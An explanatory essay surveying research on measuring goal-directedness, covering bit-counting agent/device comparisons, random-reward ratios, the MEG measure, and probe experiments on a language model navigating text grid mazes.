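A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("heat when it is too cold") takes about as many words as describing it as an agent ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"). The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to classify as an agent, because describing it as a device requires a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. This network only reacts to the board, so a system can count as an agent without planning.

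Orseau and colleagues tested a simple version in a simulated maze with four colored balloons. An agent had one balloon as its goal and sometimes made mistakes. A device chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. The table shows how many bits it took to account for a path as an agent's or as a device's.

| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
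| Circles, for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the first path almost certainly came from a device and the second from an agent. The random path had a 92 percent probability of coming from a device, but this means very little because neither kind of explanation was shorter than the 200 bits needed to list its moves.

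Another path led toward the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. Describing this path took 93 bits if it was attributed to a device, 133 if to an agent with a single fixed goal, and only 44 if to an agent that could change its goal along the way. An observer who considers only fixed goals might therefore mistake a naïve hyperbolic discounter, who abandons plans halfway, for a device.

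These paths contain no information about patience. The definition of an agent includes a discount factor, γ, but the only reward in the maze is for reaching the balloon, so the shortest route is best for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The comparison has a problem if a device can be any computer program, because one such program is a general planner with a goal written into it. The best device explanation is then never longer than the best agent explanation by more than the length of the planner, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for their running time, which counts against this kind of device. But agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice.

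### Goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who responded to Shah's construction by looking for better assumptions, compares the length of a goal with the difficulty of achieving it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give a formula for this definition, which in simplified form is

g(π) = max over u of [K(π′) − K(u)]

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π according to the utility function u. (The full formula also searches over the computers on which K could be measured.)

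This measure handles both of Shah's examples. If an agent follows a table of random actions, a utility function that rewards exactly those actions is about as long as the table, so the agent's score is close to zero. A robot that always twitches has a very short program, and its score can't be higher than the length of that program. Any discount schedule counts as part of u, so a single discount factor γ adds a few bits to K(u), while a schedule that sets each date's discount separately adds more bits for every date.

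No algorithm can calculate K in general, so this definition is mainly of theoretical interest. K also doesn't account for running time. Given enough time, a short program could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, so even a perfect player may not score very high. The score is infinite for AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run.

### Random rewards and random policies

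Xu and Rivera propose a measure that is easier to estimate. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to draw a random reward for each possible move and find the best policy for those rewards. The other is to pick a policy at random. The score is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy)

If G is 8, it takes three fewer bits to pick out the policy from the optimal ones than from all policies, because 8 is 2³.

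The robot in two rooms shows how much the answer depends on discounting. The robot has four possible policies and four possible moves (such as staying in A or going from A to B), and each move gets a random reward between −1 and 1. The table gives the value of G for each policy.

| Policy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End up in A from either room | 1 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| End up in B from either room | 1 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
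| Always switch | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Always stay where it is | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

With a γ of 0, the robot takes whichever move has the higher immediate reward, so all four policies are equally likely and the measure can't distinguish any of them from a random policy. A patient robot will hardly ever stay in whichever room it starts in, because one room is usually better and moving there sacrifices little reward in the long run. If rewards depend only on the room, the first two policies score 2 and the others 0 for any γ above zero.

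Xu and Rivera tested the measure in 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a γ of 0.9. In half, they calculated the best policy for a random set of rewards, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from rewards, G is p/(1 − p).

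The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states could be reached from the states it visited. Policies that stayed put less and kept more options open scored higher, as Turner and colleagues' work on power would suggest. But the classifier couldn't separate policies for ordinary random rewards from policies for sparse rewards, where only some moves earn anything. And when actions had random effects, 10,000 reward functions produced almost as many different best policies, so there was little for the ratio to measure.

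A test in a taxi-driving game was less encouraging. Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that they moved in about half of the situations where they had stayed still. The classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It may have learned to reward movement, which goes along with having a goal in many environments but can also occur without one.

### How well does a goal predict?

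MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a specific utility function and ask how much better it predicts an agent's actions than guessing at random does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[sum over decisions of (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions. The policy π_β favors actions with higher utility, and β sets how strongly. "Maximum entropy" means that π_β is as random as a policy can be while achieving a given expected utility, so using it adds no other assumptions about the agent.

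In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction is an 80 percent chance of going that way. The score is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 + ln 2, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is one bit. For the robot that makes 100 four-way choices, the highest possible score is 200 bits.

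A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues chose this because consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success. They mention that others can give such a mouse a negative score if they prefer.

The formula adds up utility from different steps without discounting, which can make an impatient agent seem barely goal-directed. Suppose a robot can take 1 unit of charge now or wait one step for more, which is 1.5 units in half of its choices and 3 units in the other half. If its discount factor γ is 0.5, it never waits for 1.5 units and always waits for 3. A utility function that just counts units of charge implies that waiting is better in both cases, so the robot scores only 0.15 per choice. If the observer discounts the later charge by any γ between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot scores the maximum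 of 0.69. Specifying this range takes less than 2 bits, which the better predictions make up for after two or three choices.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure uses the best one from some set. Shah's construction would then give every deterministic policy the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues let utility depend on states but not on the agent's own actions. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. Their measure therefore restricts what a goal can be about, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does, rather than how complex it can be.

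The experiment tested the measure on a small grid where wind can blow the agent off a cliff. The agent followed the best policy for reaching a goal area of one to four squares. The table compares the score for the actual reward with that for the best reward a neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal area | Actual reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
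| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal area is usually easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The second score stays high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts that behavior better. The network should have done at least as well as the actual reward in the first row, but this kind of search can miss the best answer.

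One of their theorems limits what the measure can show about how far ahead an agent looks. Suppose studying tonight affects a student's grade next week only through how well prepared she is tomorrow. Then some utility function over tomorrow's preparation predicts her studying at least as well as any utility function over next week's grade. An observer can use this to detect long-term goals without waiting a week. But a high score for tomorrow's preparation doesn't show whether she cares about anything later.

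### Goals and abilities in language models

When a language model fails at a task, it may be unable to do better, or it may not be using all of its ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). According to Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the method first measures the relevant abilities in controlled settings, then works out the best performance those abilities allow and compares it with the model's actual performance.

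Suppose two models both score 60 on a task, but the first is capable of only 60 and the second is capable of 90. The first uses all of its ability, while the second uses two thirds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness, in the sense of how fully a model uses its abilities, differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

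Counting bits can also test whether a discount curve explains a language model's choices. Suppose a model makes 100 choices between a sooner and a later reward, and a hyperbolic curve predicts 90 of them. Recording the choices directly takes 100 bits. Using the curve takes about 7 bits to state its parameter k and 47 to say which predictions were wrong, which saves 46 bits. But suppose the later reward usually came first in the question, and the model picked the first option 95 times. The rule "pick the first option" then explains the choices in about 30 bits, and we have no reason to credit the model with patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the order of the options largely determined one small model's answers.

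### New environments

If the robot's goal is to reach the charger, stating that goal is enough to predict its path in every new maze, while a list of its moves has to grow by 200 bits per maze. New environments therefore add evidence that a longer record in the same maze may not provide. They can also distinguish between goals that used to lead to the same behavior. For example, offering a mouse white cheese and a yellow bar of soap can show whether it seeks cheese or yellow things.

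MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations an agent normally meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest combining the measure with an idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different consequences.

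Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, by changing its environment. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made 10 attempts at each of 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It chose a best move every time on grids without obstacles, but only 67 percent of the time in full mazes. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. This rules out simple habits such as a preference for going right.

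Arghal and colleagues also added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal therefore predicts most of its behavior, but not its attraction to useless keys. The researchers suspect it learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

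### Looking inside the model

An agent can pursue its goal well and still make a wrong move because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Behavior alone may not show this, so Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe applied to the activity just before the model began reasoning identified what was in each square with about 70 percent accuracy. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls.

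The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, though, because on an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal. The rate was 88 percent on grids with few obstacles and only 37 percent in full mazes, where chance matches are less likely.

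The model's internal activity also contained information about its plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The map became harder to recover after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 percent, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the grid to choosing a move.

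A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked didn't affect the move. So the probes show that the model has information about the goal, but not yet how that information guides its moves.

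Xu and Rivera looked for goal-directedness in the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every word fragment in a set of math solutions and others on only one or ten fragments per solution, to imitate sparse rewards. A classifier could tell these copies apart, and it still ranked them correctly when the copies had learned from a different set of math problems. But all the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text. The classifier detected how much feedback each one got, and the experiment doesn't show that the copies with less feedback had stronger goals.

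### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because any such measure describes how well a system fits a model that somebody chose. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. An observer has to decide which possibilities to consider, and can always make finer distinctions. For example, when the goal area in MacDermott and colleagues' grid had four squares, the actual reward scored 18.9 and a different reward scored 35.4, so the measure gave a higher score to a goal that the researchers hadn't set.

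Orseau and colleagues concede that their definition is relative and that the probability it gives depends on the observer's background knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues likewise say that their score measures the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, so a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong ones.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less troubling than they suggest. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If both directions lead to the same utility, MEG is zero whatever the mouse does, which is sensible because its behavior provides no evidence about whether it is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard say instead that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. In another example, two mice compete for the cheese, and each has to guess what the other will do. The calculations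 soon become unmanageable, but that doesn't show that MEG isn't objective.

If two observers measure length in different programming languages, their results differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. Suppose this is 500 bits. They might disagree about whether a robot's first 100 moves follow a pattern, since those moves take only 200 bits to list. After 100,000 moves toward one charger after another, both will agree that the moves aren't random. But they may never agree on whether the robot is an agent or a device. If any program can be a device, the advantage of the agent explanation never exceeds the length of a planner, however much they observe, and that length depends on the language. The objection is therefore strongest against the distinction between agents and devices, which Orseau and colleagues set out to measure.

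Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so running it on examples of both tasks would usually reveal which one it had learned. The weights therefore usually contain this information, even though the classifiers couldn't find it.

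One proposal is to observe systems in realistic simulations that include other agents, and to record features such as persistence without assuming any inner goal. This could reveal dangerous behavior even if nobody agreed on what the system's goal was. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what outcome the system is persisting toward.
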